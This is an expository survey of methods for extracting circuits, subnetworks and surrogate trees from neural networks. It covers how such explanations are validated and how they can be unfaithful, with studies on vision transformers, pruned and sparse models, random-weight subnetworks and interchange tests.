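Hamblin and colleagues scored every kernel by its activation times the gradient, added the scores over 2,000 images (two per ImageNet class) and kept the highest-scoring kernels. This worked better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. They measured success by the absolute value of the correlation between the channel's original activations and its activations in the circuit. This measure is lenient, because a circuit whose activations are all a tenth of the original size gets a perfect score. They point out that the original activations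 are easy to recover from such a circuit, but the later layers of the network would receive the shrunken values and might respond very differently.

### What replaces the removed parts

The values that replace removed parts can change not only a score, as in the four-channel example, but also which parts a subnetwork needs. Suppose a removed channel has an activation of 4 on half of all images and 0 on the rest. A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h − 3), where h is the channel's activation, and lowers the class score when active. If h is fixed at zero or at its average of 2, the unit stays inactive and the subnetwork doesn't need the channel. If h is taken from another image chosen at random, the unit is active half the time, and the subnetwork may fail unless it includes the channel.

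Replacing activations with zeros or with averages can also produce different subnetworks. Suppose another channel has an activation of about 10 on every image, and later units depend on that value. Setting it to zero disrupts those units, so the channel would belong to every class's subnetwork. Setting it to its average changes almost nothing, so the channel would belong to none. Averages seem better suited to explaining what distinguishes a class, because the resulting subnetworks leave out parts that do the same thing on every image.

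The choice of images used to compute the average activations also matters. Averages over zebra photographs alone would indicate a zebra, so a subnetwork with hardly any parts might still output "zebra" correctly. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this by averaging over images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In DeiT-III, a vision transformer, the resulting class circuits contain about 15% of the nodes, which are the individual activations and attention components that a mask can remove. When the removed nodes instead took their activations from an image of another class, the circuits grew to 19.8% of the nodes on a sample of 20 classes.

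### Circuits of connections in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific replacement, the activations from the same photograph with the object removed. Its method, Vi-CD, selects connections instead of nodes. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads, which pass information between patches of the image, and an MLP block, which processes each patch separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. A researcher can therefore cut the connection between two components by changing what one receives from the other, while the rest of the network still receives the original output.

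Vi-CD starts with 128 photographs of one class, all of which the original network classifies correctly. Software makes an altered copy of each photograph by removing the object and filling the gap with plausible background. Vi-CD then goes through the connections one at a time, replacing the activation each carries with the one from the altered copy. If this changes the class score by less than a set threshold, Vi-CD keeps the replacement and excludes the connection from the subnetwork.

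In ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, these circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. Żukowska and colleagues report this result as accuracy, but it is also fidelity on those images, because they tested only images that the original network classifies correctly, where the true label and the network's answer are the same. The test leaves out the network's mistakes and images of other classes, so a zebra circuit that classified every photograph as "zebra" would also score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues could combine the circuits of two classes to tell those classes apart without further training, which is some evidence against this extreme case.

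The 10% is also a share of only about 2,000 connections, because ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each and Vi-CD treats the heads of a layer as a single receiver. A circuit of 200 connections could fit in a diagram, but each connection carries the full output of a head or block, which is 768 numbers for every patch. The diagram would show which components are connected but not what information passes between them.

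Removing only the object leaves the background in the altered copy, so the cut connections still supply information about it. If the network recognises a tench partly by the angler holding it, the circuit can therefore omit the parts that detect anglers. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object, but the circuit then may not show whether the network relies on the background.

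The circuits also vary between runs. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits per class from different samples of photographs. They compared pairs by dividing the number of connections the two circuits share by the number found in either, and typically got values between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 connections share about 165. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits. They attribute the remaining variation to redundancy in the network, and suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. This weakens the claim that a class has one fixed set of parts, although a stable core would still support a more modest version.

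They also tested whether changing activations along a circuit has the expected effect. In OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they used the circuit for "rifle" to suppress signals related to weapons. This reduced the rate at which the model matched harmless images to captions with inserted danger words from 11.7% to 4.9%. Doing the same along an equal number of random connections reduced it to 8.8%. The circuit therefore has a specific effect, but random connections produced roughly two fifths of the same reduction.

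### Training a network to be sparse

A network with fewer weights might have smaller circuits that are easier to read. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they learned a mask that removed nodes and replaced them with their averages. When sparse and ordinary models performed equally well on the training text, the sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections.

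Part of this reduction may be automatic, because Gao and colleagues count each nonzero weight as a connection, and a sparse model has few nonzero weights between any group of nodes. But some of the circuits are small by any count. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow every step. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

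Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute this signal, and found that the complete model failed on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. These failures are better evidence for the circuit than its performance on the original task, because the mask was trained for that task but not to predict them.

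Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They are also new models, so their circuits do not directly explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing model, with layers that translate between the two sets of activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

For convolutional networks, the closest result concerns clusterability, which is how cleanly a network's weights divide into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that large ImageNet networks are reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights, and showed how to train networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Golechha and colleagues, 2025) found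 that convolutional networks trained for clusterability had smaller class circuits. The clusters were no more specialised for particular classes, so the smaller circuits did not come from giving each class its own cluster.

### Pruning an ordinary network

Pruning an existing network would produce sparse weights with much less computation, and it often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% after. Light pruning concentrated the maps of important pixels on fewer pixels. At 70% pruning, most of the visual concepts the network used for "parachute" had become mixtures that included text and unrelated textures.

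Suwal and colleagues did not extract circuits. After each round of pruning, they also reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained them, so the retraining may have caused some of the changes. Zhang's study, IMPACT, measures circuits directly and controls for the effects of further training. It compares DeiT-III with pruned copies that were trained further to recover their accuracy, and with an unpruned copy that received the same training.

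Zhang learned one mask for each of 100 ImageNet classes in each of the models compared, using the class's training images and an equal number of other images. Each mask covers 74,160 nodes. The training target is the model's own decision, so correcting the model's mistakes does not lower a circuit's loss. For each image, the loss compares the class's score with the highest score among the other classes, because the model predicts the class exactly when the class's score is higher.

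A circuit can be made smaller by letting it copy the model less closely, so Zhang compares sizes only at equal fidelity, measured by kappa. For each class, the least faithful circuit among the compared models sets the target. Zhang then removes the lowest-ranked nodes from every circuit until it reaches the smallest size that still meets the target. For the American alligator, the original model's circuit initially had a kappa of 0.72 and 16.7% of the nodes. The least faithful circuit, from a heavily pruned model, had a kappa of 0.68, and matching it reduced the original model's circuit to 15.8% of the nodes.

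These are the results for the original model and for two copies pruned with Wanda, a method that removes weights with a small product of weight size and input activation:

| Measure | Original model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| How much more clustered the weights are than shuffled ones | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
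| Share of the model's remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes that at least 90% of class circuits share | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |

Pruning made the weights more clustered but the circuits slightly larger. The pruned circuits contain a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the model. As a share of the remaining weights, they are slightly larger too. The additional training explains only part of this growth. In a separate comparison, additional training without pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

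Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a network's computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. This fits the results of Gao and colleagues and of Golechha and colleagues, but the studies differ in their networks, tasks and ways of counting. Zhang notes that training the same transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this directly.

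The circuits are also only moderately good copies of their models. Their target kappa averages 0.69, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the test images, since half of those images belong to the class. If the errors fall equally on both halves, a circuit also accepts about 15% of the images that the model assigns to other classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, that would mean well over 100 false positives for each true positive. Still, before trimming, the circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of the test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size.

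### How extraction settings can reverse the comparison

Differences of less than one percentage point could easily come from the extraction method, and Zhang found several settings that change the comparison. One is the treatment of LayerNorm, a step in transformers that divides a list of activations by their spread. Suppose the activations are 4, −4, 4 and −4. Their spread is 4, so LayerNorm turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1. If a mask replaces the last two with their average of 0, the spread falls to 2.83, and LayerNorm turns the first two into 1.41 and −1.41. Removing some nodes has amplified the others, much as gates above 1 do in Distillation Guided Routing.

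Jacob Drori had already described this problem in circuits from sparse language models. Zhang prevents the amplification by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it does in the full model. Allowing amplification would bias the comparison, because it helps the original model's circuits more than those of the heavily pruned models. In a test on 20 classes, a model with 90% of its weights removed was compared with the original. Without amplification, its circuits were 0.29 percentage points larger than the original's, and with amplification they were 2.32 points smaller. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

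The measure of fidelity also affects how large the circuits appear. The heavily pruned models rarely predict some classes, so chance agreement is high, as in the heron example. When Zhang matched circuits by simple agreement instead of kappa, the average circuit of one of these models shrank from 15.9% to 14.2% of the nodes and seemed smaller than the original model's. The order of the training images matters too. When the mask was trained on all images of the class before any others, the same pruned model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's, compared with 1.46 points when the images were shuffled.

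A more basic problem with training a mask on the true labels is that choosing which nodes to keep can create a rule that the full model does not follow, even though every remaining weight is original. Zhang trained masks to make the model give images of one class the label of an unrelated class, which the original model does not do. Masks that kept 19.0% of the nodes did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Masks trained on random labels stayed near 50%, so the masks were not simply memorising images. Testing a class mask on new images doesn't rule out this problem, because the created rule works on them too.

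The absolute size of the circuits also depends on the settings. When Zhang raised the penalty on size fourfold, the original model's circuits shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes. A circuit trained with a higher penalty could also match the fidelity of a trimmed circuit while using about seven percentage points fewer of the nodes, so 15% is not the smallest possible size. The comparison between the original and pruned models is more reliable, because the pruned models' circuits were larger at all three penalties Zhang tried, and no setting made them clearly smaller.

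### Restoring weights inside a circuit

Zhang also tested whether class circuits contain the weights that their class depends on. Zhang first removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, which damaged some classes much more than others. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored some of the removed weights that connect two nodes of that class's circuit, as found in the original model. With the rest of the model still pruned, Zhang measured how much of the drop in the correct class's log-probability this reversed.

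After Wanda pruning, restoring weights inside each class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage across the 100 classes. These weights are about 3.6% of those in the model's layers. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Pruning had cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring their circuit brought it back to 92%. With a pruning method that removes the smallest weights, restoring each class's own circuit undid 81% of the damage.

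Zhang also tested whether the circuits did better only because they contained more important kinds of weights, such as those in certain layers. The control restored weights from outside the circuit with the same distribution over layers and over the scores that Wanda uses for pruning. With exactly the same number of weights, restoring the circuit undid 94% of the damage and restoring the control weights undid 8%.

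Wang and colleagues did not run this kind of control when they switched off the channels selected for single images. The test shows that the circuits identify weights that matter especially to their own class, which a mask that had only created a convenient new rule would be unlikely to do. It does not show that the circuit works alone, because the pruned model still has 30% of its other weights. Zhang also ran the test only on circuits from the original model.

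Zhang also checked whether the repairs caused false alarms, where the model assigns other images to the class. Restoring the circuits raised the share of such images by only 0.1 percentage points, while restoring some weights chosen by gradients in the pruned model raised it by 60 to 88 points. The best alternative that passed this check, ranking weights by their importance for the class's images, undid 65% of the damage from Wanda pruning.

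In models that were pruned of 90% of their weights and then trained further, classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The association remained after Zhang accounted for six other factors, including the original model's confidence and its accuracy on the class. But adding circuit size to these factors clearly improved predictions of accuracy loss for new classes only when the pruning method removed the smallest weights, not when it was Wanda.

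## Whether matching outputs show a matching mechanism

Two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both give the same output for every list of numbers, so each has perfect fidelity to the other. But when sorting 4, 2, 3, 1, merge sort passes through the arrangement 2, 4, 1, 3, in which each half is sorted, and insertion sort does not. An explanation of merge sort based on insertion sort's code would therefore give the right output for every list but the wrong steps.

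An extracted model with perfect fidelity may be just as wrong about a network. The argument from its outputs to the network's mechanism goes roughly like this:

1. The extracted model gives the same answers as the original network.
2. The extracted model is small.
3. A model this small would not give the same answers unless it worked as the network does.
4. So the extracted model describes how the network decides.

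Testing can establish that an extracted model's answers match the network's only for the inputs it covers. An exact tree matches a ReLU network on every input, but one network can have several exact trees with different tests at their nodes, so even an exact match doesn't establish a matching mechanism. Small size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher searched for a small model and may have tried an enormous number of candidates. The inference from small size and matching outputs to a matching mechanism is the weakest step in the argument. It fails if the search can build a new function out of the network's parts, or if several different small models give the same answers.

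Two sorting programs can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, so matching outputs don't show that a surrogate tree, which shares no parts with the network, works the same way. The inference is more plausible for subnetworks, because their parts and weights come from the network itself.

### Subnetworks of untrained networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, tested how much a mask can achieve by itself. They gave networks random weights and never changed them. Instead, they trained a score for every weight, and the network used only the highest-scoring 30% of the weights in each layer. After each batch of labelled images, the score of the weight w_uv, which connects unit u to unit v, changed as follows:

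s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂L/∂I_v) Z_u w_uv.

Here L is the loss, I_v is the input to unit v, Z_u is the output of unit u, and α is the step size. The product Z_u w_uv is the amount the weight w_uv adds to v's input. If a higher input would lower the loss, weights that raise the input get higher scores. Weights that repeatedly change the input in the direction that lowers the loss therefore enter the subnetwork, and others drop out.

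These are the best results on ImageNet, next to those of ordinary trained networks:

| Network | Weights used | Weights trained? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, complete | 21.8 million | Yes | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, complete | 25 million | Yes | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, complete | 69 million | Yes | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, 30% kept | 7.6 million | No | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101, 30% kept | 13 million | No | 72.3% |
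| Wide ResNet-50, 30% kept | 20.6 million | No | 73.3% |

In the three untrained networks, all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, which was random. All the information these subnetworks hold about ImageNet therefore comes from which weights were kept.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by the number of possible subnetworks. Suppose that a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of working well. If there are S subnetworks and we treat them as independent, the probability that none of them works is

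(1 − q)^S,

which approaches zero as S grows. The number of ways to keep 30% of Wide ResNet-50's weights has about 18 million digits, so good subnetworks can be extraordinarily rare and still exist. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, which is also where the number of possible choices is largest. With nearly all the weights kept, the outputs were random.

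Methods that learn a mask for extraction run a similar search, since they hold the weights fixed and train the mask to lower a loss. Hamblin and colleagues' condition is that each weight either keeps its original value or becomes zero. Ramanujan and colleagues' subnetworks also meet this condition, so it doesn't prevent a search from building a new mechanism.

These particular subnetworks would fail a fidelity test. The complete untrained network's predictions are random, so a subnetwork that classifies well rarely matches them. The search also selected from tens of millions of weights, while Distillation Guided Routing sets only one gate per channel. A coarser mask is probably much less able to create a function, though the experiment doesn't show how much less.

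Masks can also give a trained network functions it didn't have. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and taught it new tasks by learning which weights to switch off. Each task also got a new last layer, so the mask's contribution is the improvement over training that layer alone. On hand-drawn sketches in 250 categories, training only the new last layer gave an error rate of 58.5%. Adding the mask reduced this to 22.7%, slightly better than the 23.5% from retraining all the weights. On bird species, the three error rates were 36.5%, 21.0% and 21.3%, in the same order.

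Zhang's masks did something similar with whole nodes, making a vision transformer give one class the label of an unrelated class. In these cases we know the search created the function, because the original network did not perform it. But if a mask created a new way of doing what the network already does, the outputs would match and fidelity would be high. Comparing outputs could not distinguish this from finding the network's own method.

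Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that if removed activations are replaced with zeros or averages, the search "might simply learn a new solution". They instead use activations from an altered input that has a different correct answer. For example, if the original sentence is about a war that started in 1950, the altered one has 1901. The replacement activations are then misleading, so the mask has to keep parts that distinguish the two inputs. This seems a useful safeguard, but it does not guarantee that the kept parts work together as they did in the full network.

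### Many explanations for one small network

If only one small subnetwork could reproduce a network's outputs, finding it would be strong evidence about the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

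Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to assign every unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 explanations in total for a network with 18 connections.

The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could carry out its steps. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed a strict test with swapped activations, explained below. Larger networks had more explanations of both kinds. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

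These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because a working subnetwork with a harmless connection added is counted as another explanation. Some of the algorithms also differ very little. In one network, two of the four that fit can use the same units and differ only in whether a unit stands for "A and B" or its negation. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation either.

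Their evidence about larger networks is limited. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last layers. Those layers contain only 21 of the network's roughly 117,000 connections, so the resulting circuits for the whole network could be almost identical. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also tended to have fewer explanations than those trained on one, at least up to four gates. A classifier that has to separate 1,000 categories may therefore have fewer alternative explanations than a network that only computes XOR, but nobody can list all its subnetworks to check.

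Different circuits can also be variants of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, which was to repeat a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that had appeared earlier in the text. The circuits extracted using common tokens contained different connections from those extracted using rare ones.

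Finding different circuits for common and rare tokens does not establish that a model uses separate mechanisms for them. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also gave different circuits, and connections found only with one group helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and their tests did distinguish the circuits for those rules.

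The study weakens the argument that finding many circuits in a network must mean the network has many mechanisms. It also gives a reason to repeat a search and look for the parts that recur, like the stable core in Żukowska and colleagues' image circuits. A single mask contains both that core and connections that the search could have replaced with others.

### Circuits that follow a different rule

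Gao and colleagues' sparse language models have circuits small enough to read completely, so researchers can check whether the circuits describe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar two-layer models on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, but the circuits did not always work the same way as the full models.

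One task was finishing sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori trained the masks only on sentences where the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits did well enough on the training sentences to count. Many of those 77 were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, so they followed the rule based on the second name.

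Some units also played different roles in the circuit and in the complete model, as with dead units in image classifiers. In the complete model, one attention head focused on the name in the sentence, but in the circuit it spread its attention evenly over all the words. This still worked because the circuit kept only units that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. Another unit was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.

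Drori also trained masks for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. Choosing the right pronoun took only about 10 nodes, so size provides some evidence that a behaviour was already present, but a 30-node circuit would look impressively small without that comparison.

These results do not apply fully to Gao and colleagues' own circuits. Drori replaced removed activations with zeros because this made the circuits smaller, but concedes that averages, which Gao and colleagues used, might have made them more faithful. The masks were also trained to produce correct answers, not to reproduce the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the complete model makes on long lists, so their method can find circuits that describe the model. Drori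 criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

In a reply to Drori's post, one reader objected to the argument from untrained networks by comparing it to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until a usable screw turns up. Finding one would not prove that we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape. The reader had confused these results with earlier ones about subnetworks that receive further training, and later accepted the correction. The comparison is still helpful because a successful search is weaker evidence if the same search would also succeed on random material. How much weaker depends on how often it would succeed.

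Another reply explained that a search with many nodes to remove could produce a misleading circuit by choosing removals whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The reply proposed a harsher restoration test in which a second algorithm restores the removed nodes that do the most damage when put back. The algorithm must choose the same nodes for a whole batch of inputs, because choosing separately for each input could let it break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

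### Tests that go beyond matching outputs

No single test establishes that an extracted model is faithful, but each of these can rule out a particular alternative:

| Test | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Remove the selected part from the complete network | The network can do the task equally well without this part |
| Compare the selected part with random parts of equal size | Any part of that size would do |
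| Run the same search on a randomised network | The search would succeed whatever the network had learned |
| Change intermediate values | The answers match but the steps that lead to them do not |
| Use inputs unlike those used for extraction | The match depends on a coincidence in those inputs |

*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, combines removal tests with comparisons against random parts of equal size. It also checks whether a circuit contains the components that people had already identified for the same behaviour. This check would be valuable for image classifiers, but few of their behaviours have a known circuit.

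Removing a subnetwork is most informative when it damages one ability and spares another, because general damage from removing many weights would affect both. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained ResNet-50 and two other image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one version, the other three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then learned a mask to find a subnetwork that recognises "inside" while ignoring "touching", and removed that subnetwork from the full network. If the network handles the two properties in separate parts, it should then do worse on "inside" than on "touching". Many of the models they studied showed this kind of separation, though it was usually imperfect.

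A removal test can also miss a part that the network uses, because another part may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as a central reason why causal experiments on networks allow several incompatible explanations.

Comparing a trained mask with random subnetworks of equal size is a weak test. In an untrained ImageNet network, a random subnetwork would be right about 0.1% of the time, while the subnetworks Ramanujan and colleagues selected were right up to 73.3% of the time. The selected subnetworks would easily pass the test, even though the network had learned nothing.

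**Searching a randomised network** addresses that problem by showing how good an explanation a method produces when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the entire interpretability method on networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the real network were no different from them, the probability that it would score highest would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

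Ramanujan and colleagues' results can serve as a rough reference for masks over single weights. In their work, a mask that kept 30% of an untrained ResNet-50's weights reached 68.6% accuracy. If a mask that kept the same share of a trained ResNet-50's weights reached 70%, that accuracy would be poor evidence that the mask had found something the network learned. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, or randomise only one block of layers to test whether the explanation depends on what that block learned.

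Changing intermediate values can distinguish the two sorting programs, even though they return the same output for every list. Suppose we pause insertion sort when it has placed three numbers and merge sort when it has sorted both halves. Insertion sort's memory holds 2, 3, 4, 1, and merge sort's holds 2, 4, 1, 3. If we swap the first two numbers in each and let the programs finish, insertion sort returns 1, 3, 2, 4 and merge sort returns 1, 3, 4, 2.

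The version for networks is called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but copies some activations from a run on another input, the source. The extracted model gets the corresponding change. With n possible inputs, the interchange accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[A(b, s) = N(b, s)],

where A(b, s) is the extracted model's answer for base b with an intermediate value from source s, and N(b, s) is the network's. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

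Such a test would suit Chyung and colleagues' tree, in which a wheel indicates a car and an eyebrow without a wheel indicates a person. A researcher could copy the activations that represent "wheel" from the network's run on a photograph of a car into its run on a photograph of a person. The tree predicts that the output will change to "car". If the output is still "person", the network does not use the wheel as the tree does.

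All 159 placements in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network achieved perfect interchange accuracy, so a perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation. The result also depends on which activations the researcher matches with each step of the proposed algorithm. If the matching is flexible enough, a network can pass without carrying out that algorithm.

Unusual inputs revealed that Drori's circuits used the wrong pronoun rule. For image classifiers, a researcher might extract a model using ordinary photographs, then test it on drawings or on objects in unfamiliar surroundings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for making circuits less dependent on the particular examples used to find them. The method works with any search algorithm and mathematically guarantees robustness to changes in the example set, although a stable search could still find the same wrong circuit every time.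 In tests on a ResNet, a vision transformer and a language model, certified circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and worked better on unfamiliar data.

Matching outputs on unusual inputs also don't prove that two networks use the same mechanism. In an online discussion of models that imitate language models, Georg Lange gives the example of two networks that multiply any two numbers correctly. One might add the first number repeatedly, while the other uses the method taught in school. Their outputs would be the same for every pair of numbers, so comparing outputs could not reveal that their methods differ.

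Results also depend on the details of each experiment. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that one such choice could change a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Accuracy was higher when they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected.

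### A joint standard from tabular models

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a standard that combines several of these measures. They did not study image networks. Their models fill in missing labels in a table by using the rows that already have labels, and the researchers looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

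- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Its answers agree with the model's at a kappa of at least 0.8.
- It still works after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

The proposed rule for TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each receives in one late layer. This rule met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the model's internal representations of each class and chooses the class with the nearest average. It met all four criteria on 43 datasets. The thresholds are conventional, but moving those for correlation and accuracy by 0.05 changed the counts by only a few datasets.

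Like the sorting programs, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 produce similar results in different ways, at least in how they turn internal representations into answers. Their accuracies are almost equal, at 85.4% and 86.4%. But when Biloš and colleagues applied each model's rule to the other's representations, accuracy fell to 52.3% for TabPFNv2 and 47.0% for TabICLv2. They also made the attention in TabPFNv2's late layer uniform, which reduced its accuracy from 87% to 49%. This supports the claim that TabPFNv2 needs that layer's attention pattern to make its predictions.

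Biloš and colleagues nevertheless write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". This caution is sensible because three of the four criteria compare only outputs. Each rule also takes the network's own attention weights or representations as input, so it leaves most of the computation unexplained, as does a tree that replaces only the last layer of an image classifier.

Some of the extracted models described in earlier sections would fail even the criteria for outputs. Srinivas and Sheet's trees lose too much accuracy, and the average kappa of Zhang's trimmed class circuits is too low.

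For subnetworks, however, the criterion about intervention would be too easy to meet. Researchers obtain a subnetwork's answers by preserving only the named components, so a subnetwork that meets the other three criteria automatically meets this one. Even a mask that had created a new function with the right outputs would meet all four. Subnetworks would need a different fourth criterion, such as an interchange test or agreement on inputs unlike those used to train the mask.

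## Whether an approximate model can explain the original

Every readable tree that researchers have extracted from an image classifier disagrees with the classifier on some images. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on such approximations to explain decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical treatment. If an explanation model agreed with the original completely, she writes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. A simpler model must therefore disagree with the original on some inputs, and its explanations for those inputs are wrong. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Users cannot tell which ones, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the original model.

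### How far Rudin's argument holds

A simpler model that agreed with the original on every input might still reach its answers by different steps, as with the two sorting programs. People could then use the simpler model and retire the original, as Rudin says, but they might still want to explain decisions that the original had already made.

A simpler model can also agree with the original everywhere, because a network can be more complicated than the function it computes. One small network that Chang and colleagues use as an illustration makes the same choices as a tree with a single test. Vidal and Ferry respond to Rudin's criticism with surrogates that must match the original on every input. For image classifiers, however, nobody has found a readable tree that does this, so her claim holds in practice.

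When the two models disagree, the extracted model's explanation is certainly wrong. If a tree labels a photograph a wolf and the network labels it a husky, the path through the tree leads to an answer the network did not give. The explanation can also be wrong when the models agree, so a fidelity of 90% means that at least a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and possibly many more.

Rudin makes this point with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could match COMPAS closely even if COMPAS does not. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

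Users with access to both models can identify some of the wrong explanations. They can run both models on the same image and discard the tree's explanation if the answers differ. With a fidelity of 90%, a tenth of the images would then have no explanation, but every remaining explanation would be for the answer the network gave. This check cannot detect cases where the tree reaches the network's answer for different reasons, and it does not help people who receive only the explanation.

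A bad explanation does not show that the original network is untrustworthy. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, think that a reliable record of accuracy is sometimes enough reason to trust a network that nobody understands. They consider such trust safer for standardised scans of a single organ than for more varied images, because a new scan is less likely to differ from earlier ones in some crucial way.

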